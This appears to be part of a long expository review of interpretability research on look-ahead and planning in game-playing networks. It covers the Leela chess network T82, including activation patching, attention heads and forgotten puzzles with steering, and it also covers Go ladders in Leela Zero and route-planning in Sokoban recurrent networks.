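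The other heads don't suggest a single procedure either. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while L12H17 matters more when it doesn't, mainly in puzzles longer than three moves. In the 122 and 123 sets, patching any single head has little effect. The 3rd move's square still matters in 123 puzzles, so its information must reach the output somehow, perhaps through many heads that each carry a little. The clearest account of how T82 moves information about the future therefore covers sacrifices, especially mating sacrifices.

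### Two ways to begin

To test whether T82 considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles with two promising first moves. T82 had to give each move a probability of at least 30%, and then give at least 70% to one reply and to one follow-up in each branch. One branch had to be the puzzle's official solution. The first and third moves of the two branches had to land on four different squares, so that he could disturb each separately. He excluded puzzles whose solution was a mate, because T82 seemed to treat mates differently. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

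Cruz prepared altered boards on which the first moves of both branches, A and B, were still legal but T82 scored them much lower. He then patched one square at a time. Patching the square of B's first move raised the log odds of A's first move, as expected, since T82 scores a move partly from its target square. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the log odds of A's first move too, and the reverse also held. Information about a later move in one branch therefore affects the choice between the two first moves.

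Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose T82 gives A 45%, B 45% and all other moves 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes nothing else, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, a gain of 18 percentage points even though A's score hasn't changed.

This explanation still allows for comparison. A network that scored each first move by working out its continuation, then favoured the higher score, would be searching in the sense used here, even if it compared the lines only at the output. Cruz's test can't show whether T82 works out the continuations or recognises two familiar combinations, each of which raises the score of its own first move. It also can't show that T82 does anything more elaborate, such as dropping one line after finding a better one.

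Comparing A's probability with that of the moves other than B might show whether the branches interact inside the network. In the example, A is 4.5 times as likely as all moves other than A and B combined, both before and after B's score falls. If patching B's third move changed that ratio, the patch would be doing more than reducing B's probability. Cruz reports only the log odds of the two first moves.

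The averages also don't show that both lines matter in the same position. T82 might follow only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others, and the averages would still show an effect for both. Ruling this out would require results for individual puzzles. The published plots cover only four sets, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Cruz notes that T82's preference between the branches was noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

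L12H12 seems to treat the branches separately in these puzzles. It links each branch's third move to that branch's first move, with little connection between branches. Cruz then looked for positions where two different first moves each forced mate in two. He found no suitable ones among the Lichess puzzles, so he composed some by hand. In these, the head also linked the third move of one branch to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that T82 may be evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way. The head may equally be linking important squares near the king without keeping the lines separate. T82 chose neither mate in one of these simple compositions, so the compositions may be too unlike its training games to reveal much about its usual methods.

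Work on BT4 also suggests that the network assesses candidate moves in parallel. Lin and colleagues replaced the network's layers with simplified versions in which only a few features are active at a time. They suppressed features one by one to find which ones affected each candidate move and how those features influenced one another. The chains of features behind different moves ran largely in parallel and converged on each move's source and target squares in later layers. This agrees with Cruz's account of separate branches. But the chains trace the computation behind a move on the present board, and a network could have parallel chains without working out what happens after each move.

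The process can be unreliable, as one of Lin and colleagues' examples shows. In the position described earlier, BT4 prefers a pawn capture to mate in one, and they attribute this preference partly to features that give too much weight to the g2 pawn's defensive role. Any search program would find the mate by trying the queen move and checking whether Black had a legal reply.

### p.b.'s test on composed problems

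The LessWrong user p.b., who described the pattern behind the knight sacrifice in a comment, tried to test whether Leela looks ahead or recognises such patterns (*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, September 2024). For p.b., the question about squares like h4 is "not whether this information is there but how it got there." A network should need less data to learn a general algorithm than to learn every condition each pattern depends on.

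The test used both of Leela's outputs, policy and value. If the network picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value output should rate the position as almost certainly won. That rating may be lower if the network picks the move only because it looks right.

p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. People compose these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions often look unlike those in real games. p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White was winning easily and the hard part was finding the *fastest* mate, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. then kept only the 1,895 positions with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves by White. p.b. identifies the network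 only as "the Leela network", without giving a version.

The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, and did better on longer mates than on shorter ones. It estimated White's chance of winning at around 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of length, and at around 30% for those it missed. The two sets of estimates had similar distributions. When White was far enough behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even though the network had chosen the winning move.

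p.b. argued that a player who calculates should find longer mates harder and should become much more confident on finding one, as a human does. The network did neither. The conclusion was that the results were compatible with a little look-ahead, but that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of the network's success at solving puzzles or predicting results.

The result on length is weak evidence. p.b. suggested that shorter compositions have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put something beautiful. If so, a network that did look ahead might also do worse on the short problems. In the Lichess puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used, accuracy falls as mates get longer. p.b. expected this of a network that calculates, but pattern recognition could also produce it.

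The value estimates are harder to explain away, and they are good evidence that the network usually had not found the mate. They averaged 40% on the solved mates, so at least 55% of those mates must have had estimates below 90%. In most of these problems, then, the network found the first move while its value estimate was too low for a forced win.

It is not conclusive, because the two outputs can use the same information differently. The value output may give great weight to material, which predicts results well in ordinary games but badly in compositions. Sandmann and colleagues found disagreement in the other direction in puzzles where an intermediate layer of T82 favours the right move but the network plays another. When they played each of the two moves and reran the network, the value output preferred the position after the right move in 97.0% of cases. Neither output alone therefore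 reflects everything the network has computed.

### Jenner's reply

Jenner replied in the comments on p.b.'s post that the problems were probably too hard. He guessed that the network often didn't understand them and found the first move partly by luck, because it looked natural. His own study had used the weaker network to filter out such puzzles.

He predicted that on the composed problems the patching experiments would show smaller effects, the weak network would give the right first moves a fair amount of probability, and Leela would be less confident than on his puzzles. He also expected Leela to get later moves wrong fairly often after getting the first one right. These predictions are all easy to check, and he offered to do so if p.b. shared the data. p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this selected problems that such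 networks are bad at.

This seems a good answer to the broader conclusion. The problems test the network where look-ahead is likely to fail. The earlier study selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely to succeed, and in those puzzles the value output depended on the 3rd move's square. We can't infer much about ordinary play from either sample. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but he objected to p.b.'s claim to have ruled out a larger part.

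The rest of the exchange was about whether there is a boundary between pattern recognition and search. p.b. argued that there must be a turning point, because a network that recognises patterns improves by storing more of them, while a search algorithm can manage with less knowledge. On this view, a network that learned to search should begin to discard what it had stored, as small networks sometimes do when they suddenly learn a general rule for a simple task. p.b. did not think this had happened in Leela.

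Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but he saw no point at which stored answers give way to search. He described a spectrum from a table of stored answers to an exhaustive search with no heuristics, and placed Leela far from both ends. He said he didn't know what it would mean to put the network on one side or the other, and preferred to argue that it contains a particular structure.

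Jenner's position is more convincing here. AlphaZero's search also depends on a great deal of stored knowledge, and a network could devote most of its parameters to patterns and still use a small mechanism for following lines. But p.b. was right that readers may take "look-ahead" to mean more than the experiments showed. p.b. deliberately wrote about "search", meaning going through possible outcomes, which Jenner had not claimed to find.

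These results conflict less than they seem to, because they address different claims. Jenner's and Cruz's experiments support the claim that T82 uses information about future moves in some sharp positions. p.b.'s results count against the claim that Leela has a general and reliable way of calculating mates. Cruz's two-branch test is the only systematic test here that bears on whether the network compares lines of play, and its result would be expected from either a simple search or two patterns recognised at once.

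### An experiment that could separate them

Cruz acknowledges that he can't determine whether T82 plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Applying the same methods to more puzzles wouldn't settle the question. He suggests testing positions unlike any in the training data, or chess with slightly altered rules.

In the comments on Jenner's post, p.b. had proposed a cleaner version. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leave one type of mating combination out of the mate-prediction examples. The network would still learn to play the moves in that combination. If it looked ahead, it could follow them to the final position and recognise the mate, whereas a network that relied on patterns would have no example linking the combination to a mate. p.b. expected the trained network to fail almost every time.

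Jenner replied that the result would depend on how broad the missing type was. He expected the network to cope if the type was very narrow. He was much less sure about a broad type, such as all mates along the back row, but thought success plausible if the two outputs shared most of their computation. Shared computation also complicates the test, because what the network learns from choosing the moves could help it recognise the mate without looking ahead.

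A more informative experiment would withhold the combination from both kinds of training and vary how much is missing. One network might never see the knight sacrifice followed by mate on h4. Another might see no such sacrifice followed by a rook mate anywhere on the h column, and a third might see no mate that depends on luring a pawn away from the king. Each would then be tested on the sacrifice on g6. If the third network still found it, and patching h4 still disrupted its choice, memory of similar combinations would be a poor explanation. If even the first network failed, while solving familiar puzzles of the same length, p.b.'s account would look right. Results in between would show how general the learned rule is, which Jenner's spectrum describes but current experiments don't measure.

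Removing the examples completely would be difficult in practice. Leela learns from search results, so a position two moves before the sacrifice may have a high value or skewed visit shares only because the search found the mate. Researchers would have to remove those positions as well, or repeat the searches with the combination disabled.

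## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that T82 solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) that on some other puzzles, T82 ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but then plays a different one. In an expanded version of the paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they tested whether T82 also looks ahead on these puzzles and tried to find out what overrides the look-ahead.

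### Reading a move from a middle layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method from research on language models, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. (Logits are the scores that a network turns into probabilities.) *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, a forum post that applies the method to another chess network, describes it as sending a layer's activations through the output step "as though it were the finished product".

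This can work because a transformer's layers add their results to the activations instead of replacing them, so information keeps much the same format from layer to layer. In most current language models, the running total passes between layers unaltered, and the network rescales it once, just before the output. T82 rescales it after every addition, so the method needs adapting. If *h* is a square's activations, the attention step of each layer turns them into

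LayerNorm(α*h* + attention(*h*)).

LayerNorm shifts the square's 768 numbers so that they average zero, divides them by their standard deviation, then multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The weight α, about 2.34, gives more influence to the values that were already there. Each layer's second step has the same form, so activations taken after layer 5 have not gone through 18 rescalings that the output step depends on.

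Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the network normally up to the layer they want to read, then let the remaining layers rescale the activations without adding anything. The policy output scores the moves from all 64 squares as usual. Sandmann and colleagues also leave out the later layers' learned constants, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

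Reading a middle layer through the policy output can still mislead, because training fitted that output only to the last layer's activations. A middle layer that gives a poor reading may hold the right information in a form the output can't use. Researchers sometimes train a separate translator for each layer to match the network's final answer, but that would hide the disagreements Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

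### Playing strength by layer

They turned each layer into a player that makes the move its reading ranks highest, then held a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last and layer 14 produces the network's output. The ratings use the same scale as DeepMind's tournament.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
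| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 3 | 832 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2268 |

The rating rises quickly over the first six layers, gains only 124 points over the next six, and then rises by 1,151 in the last three, which is 60% of the total gain. The same players' ratings followed a similar but less even pattern on Lichess, where they played only other programs.

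The late rise begins in layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. Sandmann and colleagues say this is consistent with look-ahead information reaching the candidate move there. The timing is weak evidence for that, because strength would also rise late if the last layers mainly converted earlier results into the form used for the output.

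Playing strength grows fairly steadily from layer to layer, but the choice of move settles unevenly. Until about layer 12, each layer's ranking of the legal moves has little in common with the final ranking. In GPT-2 language models, by contrast, agreement with the final ranking grows almost evenly across the layers.

One of the solved puzzles closely resembles the knight sacrifice on g6, with Black attacking instead of White. The knight gives check on g3, a pawn captures it, and the rook mates on h6. At layer 6, the knight move has the highest probability, at 27%. At layers 9 and 10, a queen check that just loses the queen leads with nearly half the probability. At layer 12, an immediate rook move to h6 leads with 52%. The knight move then recovers to 49% at layer 13 and 88% at the output.

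Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move looks good because it may pin a pawn and threaten the king. It may also look good because the lens reads information about a future move as support for playing that move immediately. The network scores a move partly from its target square, and h6 is where the rook will later give mate.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters adapted from the original look-ahead study:

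- The solution has at least three moves, which excludes mates in one.
- The weak network gives the first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.
- T82 gives each of the player's later moves more than 50% on reaching it, so ignorance of the rest of the line can't explain a failure at the first move.

This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves, so there is more than one forgotten puzzle for every three solved. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also failed puzzles that their middle layers had solved.

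In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The capture's probability is 46% after layer 0 and 88% after layer 12. It then falls to 31% after layer 13 and 6% at the output, where T82's top move is to retreat the queen to c8.

Layer 0 already ranks the capture that leads to mate first, and one round of attention is too little to follow a line of play. Captures and checks often get high probabilities in early layers, and in 98.3% of the "forgotten" puzzles the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Such a move could rank first in any of many layers, and sometimes it will do so without any calculation. The label "forgotten" is therefore not evidence that the network ever computed the solution.

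### Look-ahead in the failures

The better evidence comes from repeating the original look-ahead tests on these puzzles. For patching, Sandmann and colleagues had to relax the rule for choosing altered boards. Jenner and colleagues had used boards on which the right move's probability fell below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it is often below 10% already. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

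Patching the target square of the 3rd move, or of a later move in the solution, again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the L12H12 weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, much as it had in solved ones. In 61.6% of cases, zeroing this weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

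Two of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3, gave similar results. The other two, both in layer 11, had no visible effect.

In forgotten puzzles, a probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. A probe on a network with random parameters was also less accurate in forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably because their 3rd moves are harder to guess from the position. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that T82 represents future moves less clearly when it fails.

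Sandmann and colleagues also estimated how often look-ahead is present. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they tested, patching the 3rd move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. This test is easier than the one Jenner and colleagues used, which compared the square with the most damaging of 61 others. Patching many of the squares near a threatened king would probably do more damage than patching a random one.

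Sandmann and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether look-ahead put the right move on top. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles that had passed the patching test and in which the right move still led at layer 13. When they cut the L12H12 weight, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. Cutting the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut the strongest other weight in each head. The controls have some effect because the right move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%.

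These figures are lower bounds, since information about the 3rd move can reach the 1st move's square by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead, in the sense established for solved puzzles, often contributes to a correct choice that the last layer then discards. They don't show this for most of the 8,648 puzzles, because the right move ranked first at layer 13 in only 3,781. Like the original tests, these can't distinguish a general procedure from a pattern that covers the whole combination.

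Sandmann and colleagues say that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it." The value output gives a reason to doubt that the network computes the solution. It puts the player's chance of winning at 21.6% on average in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the right move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. If the middle layers had established a forced win, one would expect the value output to be high before the move as well.

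Sandmann and colleagues propose that the rating is low because the policy will probably miss the win. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move. When they calculated this average from T82's own move probabilities, they got a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives.

That may describe the numbers correctly, but T82 learned its values from games in which a search chose the moves, and such a search almost always finds the win in these puzzles. If its value output reflected the win, it should be much higher for these positions. It seems more likely that the middle layers contain enough information about the right line to raise the first move's score, without having established that the line wins.

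### A late preference for safe play

In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, T82 replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that its last layers favour safe play, and call this preference a "safety prior". Safety here means a protected king and few threats to face, and is unrelated to AI safety.

To measure the preference, they used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 whose hand-written evaluation gives separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move *m*, they calculated how much it changes a feature's score, Δ*c*(*m*), and then averaged over the moves a layer favours:

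Δ*c*(layer) = Σ π(*m*) Δ*c*(*m*),

where π(*m*) is the probability that the lens reads from that layer. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and 40% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 centipawns.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers gave more probability to moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This fits the proposed explanation. But many things change in the last three layers, including playing strength, which rises by over a thousand points, so the shift could accompany the lost solutions without causing them.

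### Steering towards bolder moves

Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the preference directly, by steering. For each feature and layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that feature. Averaging over squares and over the same kind of ordinary game positions gave one direction *v*, a list of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. They then replaced each square's activations *h* with

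*h* + α*nv*,

where *n* is the average size of the layer's activations and α now sets the strength and sign of the push. They chose the strength on half of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

Steering T82 at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats produced the best result. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random directions achieved. With the strength fixed at α = −0.5, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting.

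This is strong evidence that a preference related to safety affects these failures, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers answers the network had already computed. Among the 10,000 general puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also solved 34.4% of those that T82 had not solved at any layer. These percentages and the totals above imply that there were about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved, so steering would have solved about 280 of the first group and 240 of the second. Nearly half of the new solutions had therefore never been the top choice at any layer.

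In some of those 240 puzzles, the right move may have ranked just behind another in a middle layer, since the lens counts a puzzle as solved only when the right move comes first. But a simpler explanation for many of them is that puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so making the network bolder will produce correct answers even where it has calculated nothing. The higher success rate in forgotten puzzles also fits this explanation, because in the separate forgotten set the right move still has a median probability of about 16% at the output and may need only a small increase to come first.

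Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the safety features merely mark captures, checks and other types of move. Features that better distinguished these types did tend to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. All four safety features did better than this relationship predicts, though the one for the player's own king safety did so only slightly. The type of move therefore explains part of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

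The most informative result comes from steering at layer 2, where a push towards exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The right move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's effect on the right move. This supports the idea of an override, though the result would be similar if the final layer simply favoured bold moves more.

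Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could steer T82 in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. If steering only uncovers sound calculations, T82 should still reject the sacrifice. They could also cut the L12H12 weight in puzzles that steering recovers and see whether the solutions disappear again.

### What training would have asked for

When the last layer switches to the quiet move in a forgotten puzzle, the switch might be correct by the standards of T82's training, because the search that supplied the targets may have preferred that move.

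To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle, with the settings of the run that generated T82's training data. The search stopped when further visits barely changed the shares, after a median of 861 visits in the forgotten puzzles. It treats every untried move at the root as a certain win, so in practice it evaluates each legal move at least once. This includes sacrifices with tiny priors, which could go untested in the simplified example earlier.

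On forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. Training on these searches would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution. The finished network guided the searches here, whereas an earlier and perhaps weaker network guided the searches that T82 learned from. But another move received the most visits in only 49 of 8,648 puzzles, so a somewhat weaker guide would probably not change the conclusion.

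The recomputed targets also make it possible to measure what the final layer contributes. The figures below are average cross-entropies between the target and the policy, so lower is better.

| Policy read after | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The final layer moves the policy further from the target in forgotten puzzles and closer to it in solved ones. Over the two sets combined, it lowers the average loss from 1.21 to 0.98, so a last layer can make some answers worse and still reduce the loss overall, even on sharp puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues think these exact positions almost certainly never came up in training. Their explanation is that T82 learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applies it in positions where it does harm. This seems more plausible than a fault in the objective.

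### How much search it takes to recover

The full engine's external search can correct the policy's first choice. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its normal settings and limits of 1 to 2,048 positions, counting a puzzle as solved if the engine played the right first move. They then repeated the test with a policy read from layer 13, keeping everything else the same.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
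|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The search recovers most forgotten puzzles quickly because the value output usually rates the position after the right move favorably. But the policy's low prior on that move delays the recovery. With its normal policy, the engine needs to search 32 positions to do slightly better than it does with the layer 13 policy and 8 positions. The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how Sandmann and colleagues chose the puzzles, since an engine that searches one position plays the policy's top move.

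The layer 13 policy is a weaker player overall than the final policy. It fails 23.3% of the solved puzzles when it plays without search, and its tournament rating is about 600 points lower. The final layer's bias toward safe moves does harm mainly in positions where those moves lose, and a network that plays without search cannot correct the choice later.

### A mechanism that does not decide the move

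The forgotten puzzles show that a network that plays the wrong move often still represents the best line, contrary to what Jenner and colleagues assumed in their preprint. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that look-ahead is absent. T82 may fail some long mates and composed problems even though look-ahead has raised the right move's score.

Researchers also cannot predict a network's move from a look-ahead mechanism alone. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, restoring the L12H12 weight raises the probability of the right move from 1.0% to 5.8%, a sixfold increase in its odds, but the losing retreat to c8 stands at 37%. Researchers also need to know what else contributes to the scores of the competing moves, and Sandmann and colleagues cannot yet explain precisely how the preference for safety works inside T82, the only network they used for their interventions.

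## Whether training on search is what produces look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all intervened on T82, which was trained on the results of searches. Sandmann and colleagues attribute both its look-ahead and its preference for safe moves to that one training objective. But none of them trained a matching network on something else, such as human moves or game results, so they can't show that training on search results made T82 look ahead. Other games and training signals offer indirect evidence about whether a network trained on search always learns to follow moves step by step, and whether a network can learn to do so without search to imitate.

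Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, did compare a network trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. They collected 10,000 Go games with human commentary and trained probes to predict, from a network's activations, which Go terms the commentary on a position would mention. The probes detected the concepts behind these terms in both networks. But terms such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move, mostly describe the present position, so this result doesn't bear on look-ahead.

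### Ladders in Go

Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, and its network also learned from self-play and search. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, switched off the search and studied how the network judges ladders, the long forced chases described earlier. The attacker captures the whole group at the edge of the board unless the defender can escape by connecting to a friendly stone already in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker. A player can tell whether a ladder works by following the chase move by move or by looking along the diagonal for a breaker.

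Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and the attacker to move. Only one board in each pair had a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, averaging on the log scale. The network therefore does distinguish ladders that work from ladders that don't in these simple cases.

The network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du copied activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the boards without one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7% of the difference.

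Channel 118 seems to record that a stone is in the way, not how the chase would end. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. The timing is also evidence against the network playing out the chase move by move. Information in this convolutional network can travel at most two points per block, so in Du's example it needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move. The channel clearly distinguishes the two boards by the fifth block. If the breaker is about eight points away along the diagonal, the chase takes around 32 moves to reach it, so the network would have had to play out about six moves per block.

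Du's results cover only simple breakers, one ladder direction and two starting lengths. The network was much worse at judging shorter and longer starting ladders, which Du attributes to players rarely playing ladders out in real games. It has separate mechanisms for the four directions, though trainees working with Du found a similar early channel for each. How the network recognises the start of a ladder is unknown, and so is most of what its later layers do with channel 118. Du didn't look for representations of individual future moves, so the network may have some.

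*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a much larger test, with 1,655,000 ladder patterns from human games. The defender escapes in half of them. The researchers froze trained Go networks and trained a small added output to predict whether the defender escapes. They say their findings agree with earlier evidence that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise ladders fully.

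Training on search therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to follow a line of play, even when every reply is forced. For most ladders, checking along the diagonal gives the right answer, and the network seems to have learned something close to this check. The knight sacrifice on g6 has no equally simple test, which may be one reason T82 looks different.

### Learning Sokoban from reward alone

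Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on four-box levels using only rewards: 10 points for completing the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step.

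The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate *v* of the reward still to come. If the reward that actually follows is *g*, training changes the parameters in the direction

(*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the probability of the action *a* that the network took and ∇ gives the direction in which log π(*a*) rises fastest. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the others less likely. No search program or human expert supplies the right action.

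Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of activations for each square from one step of the game to the next and runs its layers several times before each action. DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times, for nine rounds of computation per action, with the same parameters in each repeat. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. The best network without recurrence, a large ResNet (a convolutional network whose blocks add their outputs to their inputs), solved 96%. A network built to imagine future steps explicitly solved 84%.

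Guez and colleagues then made the trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change during the wait, but the DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra time should be of little use to a network that had learned only which pushes look good, although waiting could help for other reasons. A simpler recurrent network, with no separate activations for each square, showed no such gain.

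*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracks how the benefit of waiting changes during training. The benefit appears within the first 70 million steps, then grows for hard levels and shrinks for medium ones, perhaps because the network learns to solve more of the medium levels without the extra time.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) network by training probes. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and did far better than a probe given the same square of the board.

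Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the network's planned routes. These maps became steadily more accurate over five waiting steps. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes drops a short route that turns out to be blocked. They take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence for this is weaker than the probe evidence that the plans exist, because the examples are hand-picked.

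They also ruled out that the network stores its next ten actions as an ordered list. If it did, probes trained on the network should have been able to read off each action, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. The plan is therefore more like a route marked on the board. T82 also seems to store future moves on the squares they involve.

The strongest evidence comes from levels that Bush and colleagues designed with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. Using vectors the probes had learned, they added the "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures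 were 80.6% and 4.1%.

Jenner had wanted an experiment like this for T82. These results are better evidence that a network uses a represented plan than anything available for Leela, because damage to a network can make it play badly in many ways but is unlikely to make it complete a level by one particular route.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a DRC(3,3) network constructs its plans. Most of the network's 96 channels can be read without a probe. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will later move down.

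Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right, and could do so in either order. The network works out a route using small grids of weights, called kernels, that combine values from neighbouring squares:

1. **Starting the route.** Kernels that read the board activate the "down" and "right" channels near the box and near the target.
2. **Extending it.** Other kernels copy a channel's activation to the next square in its direction, while reversed versions extend the route backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels, which produces a turn. The network therefore tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
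3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which keep the route from running into an obstacle or past the target.
4. **Pruning.** If a route runs into an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. The route fades, and an alternative can take its place.
5. **Choosing.** On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, so a slight advantage for one of them soon becomes decisive.
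6. **Acting.** A further set of channels reads the next action from the plan at the player's square.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervention. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. When they repeatedly erased the memory held in the 59 channels that store routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still caused a fall of 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

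Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let the network keep longer routes intact and solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorized familiar layouts. Four other independently trained networks contained similar kernels. The account is still incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

Nobody has a comparable account of how T82 arrives at a square like h4, and the known parts of its mechanism work differently from the Sokoban network's. The Sokoban network extends a route by repeatedly applying the same kernels, which move activation between neighbouring squares, whereas L12H12 links distant squares in a single step. The Sokoban network also keeps its plan from one action to the next, while T82 computes each move from scratch and in a game with an opponent.

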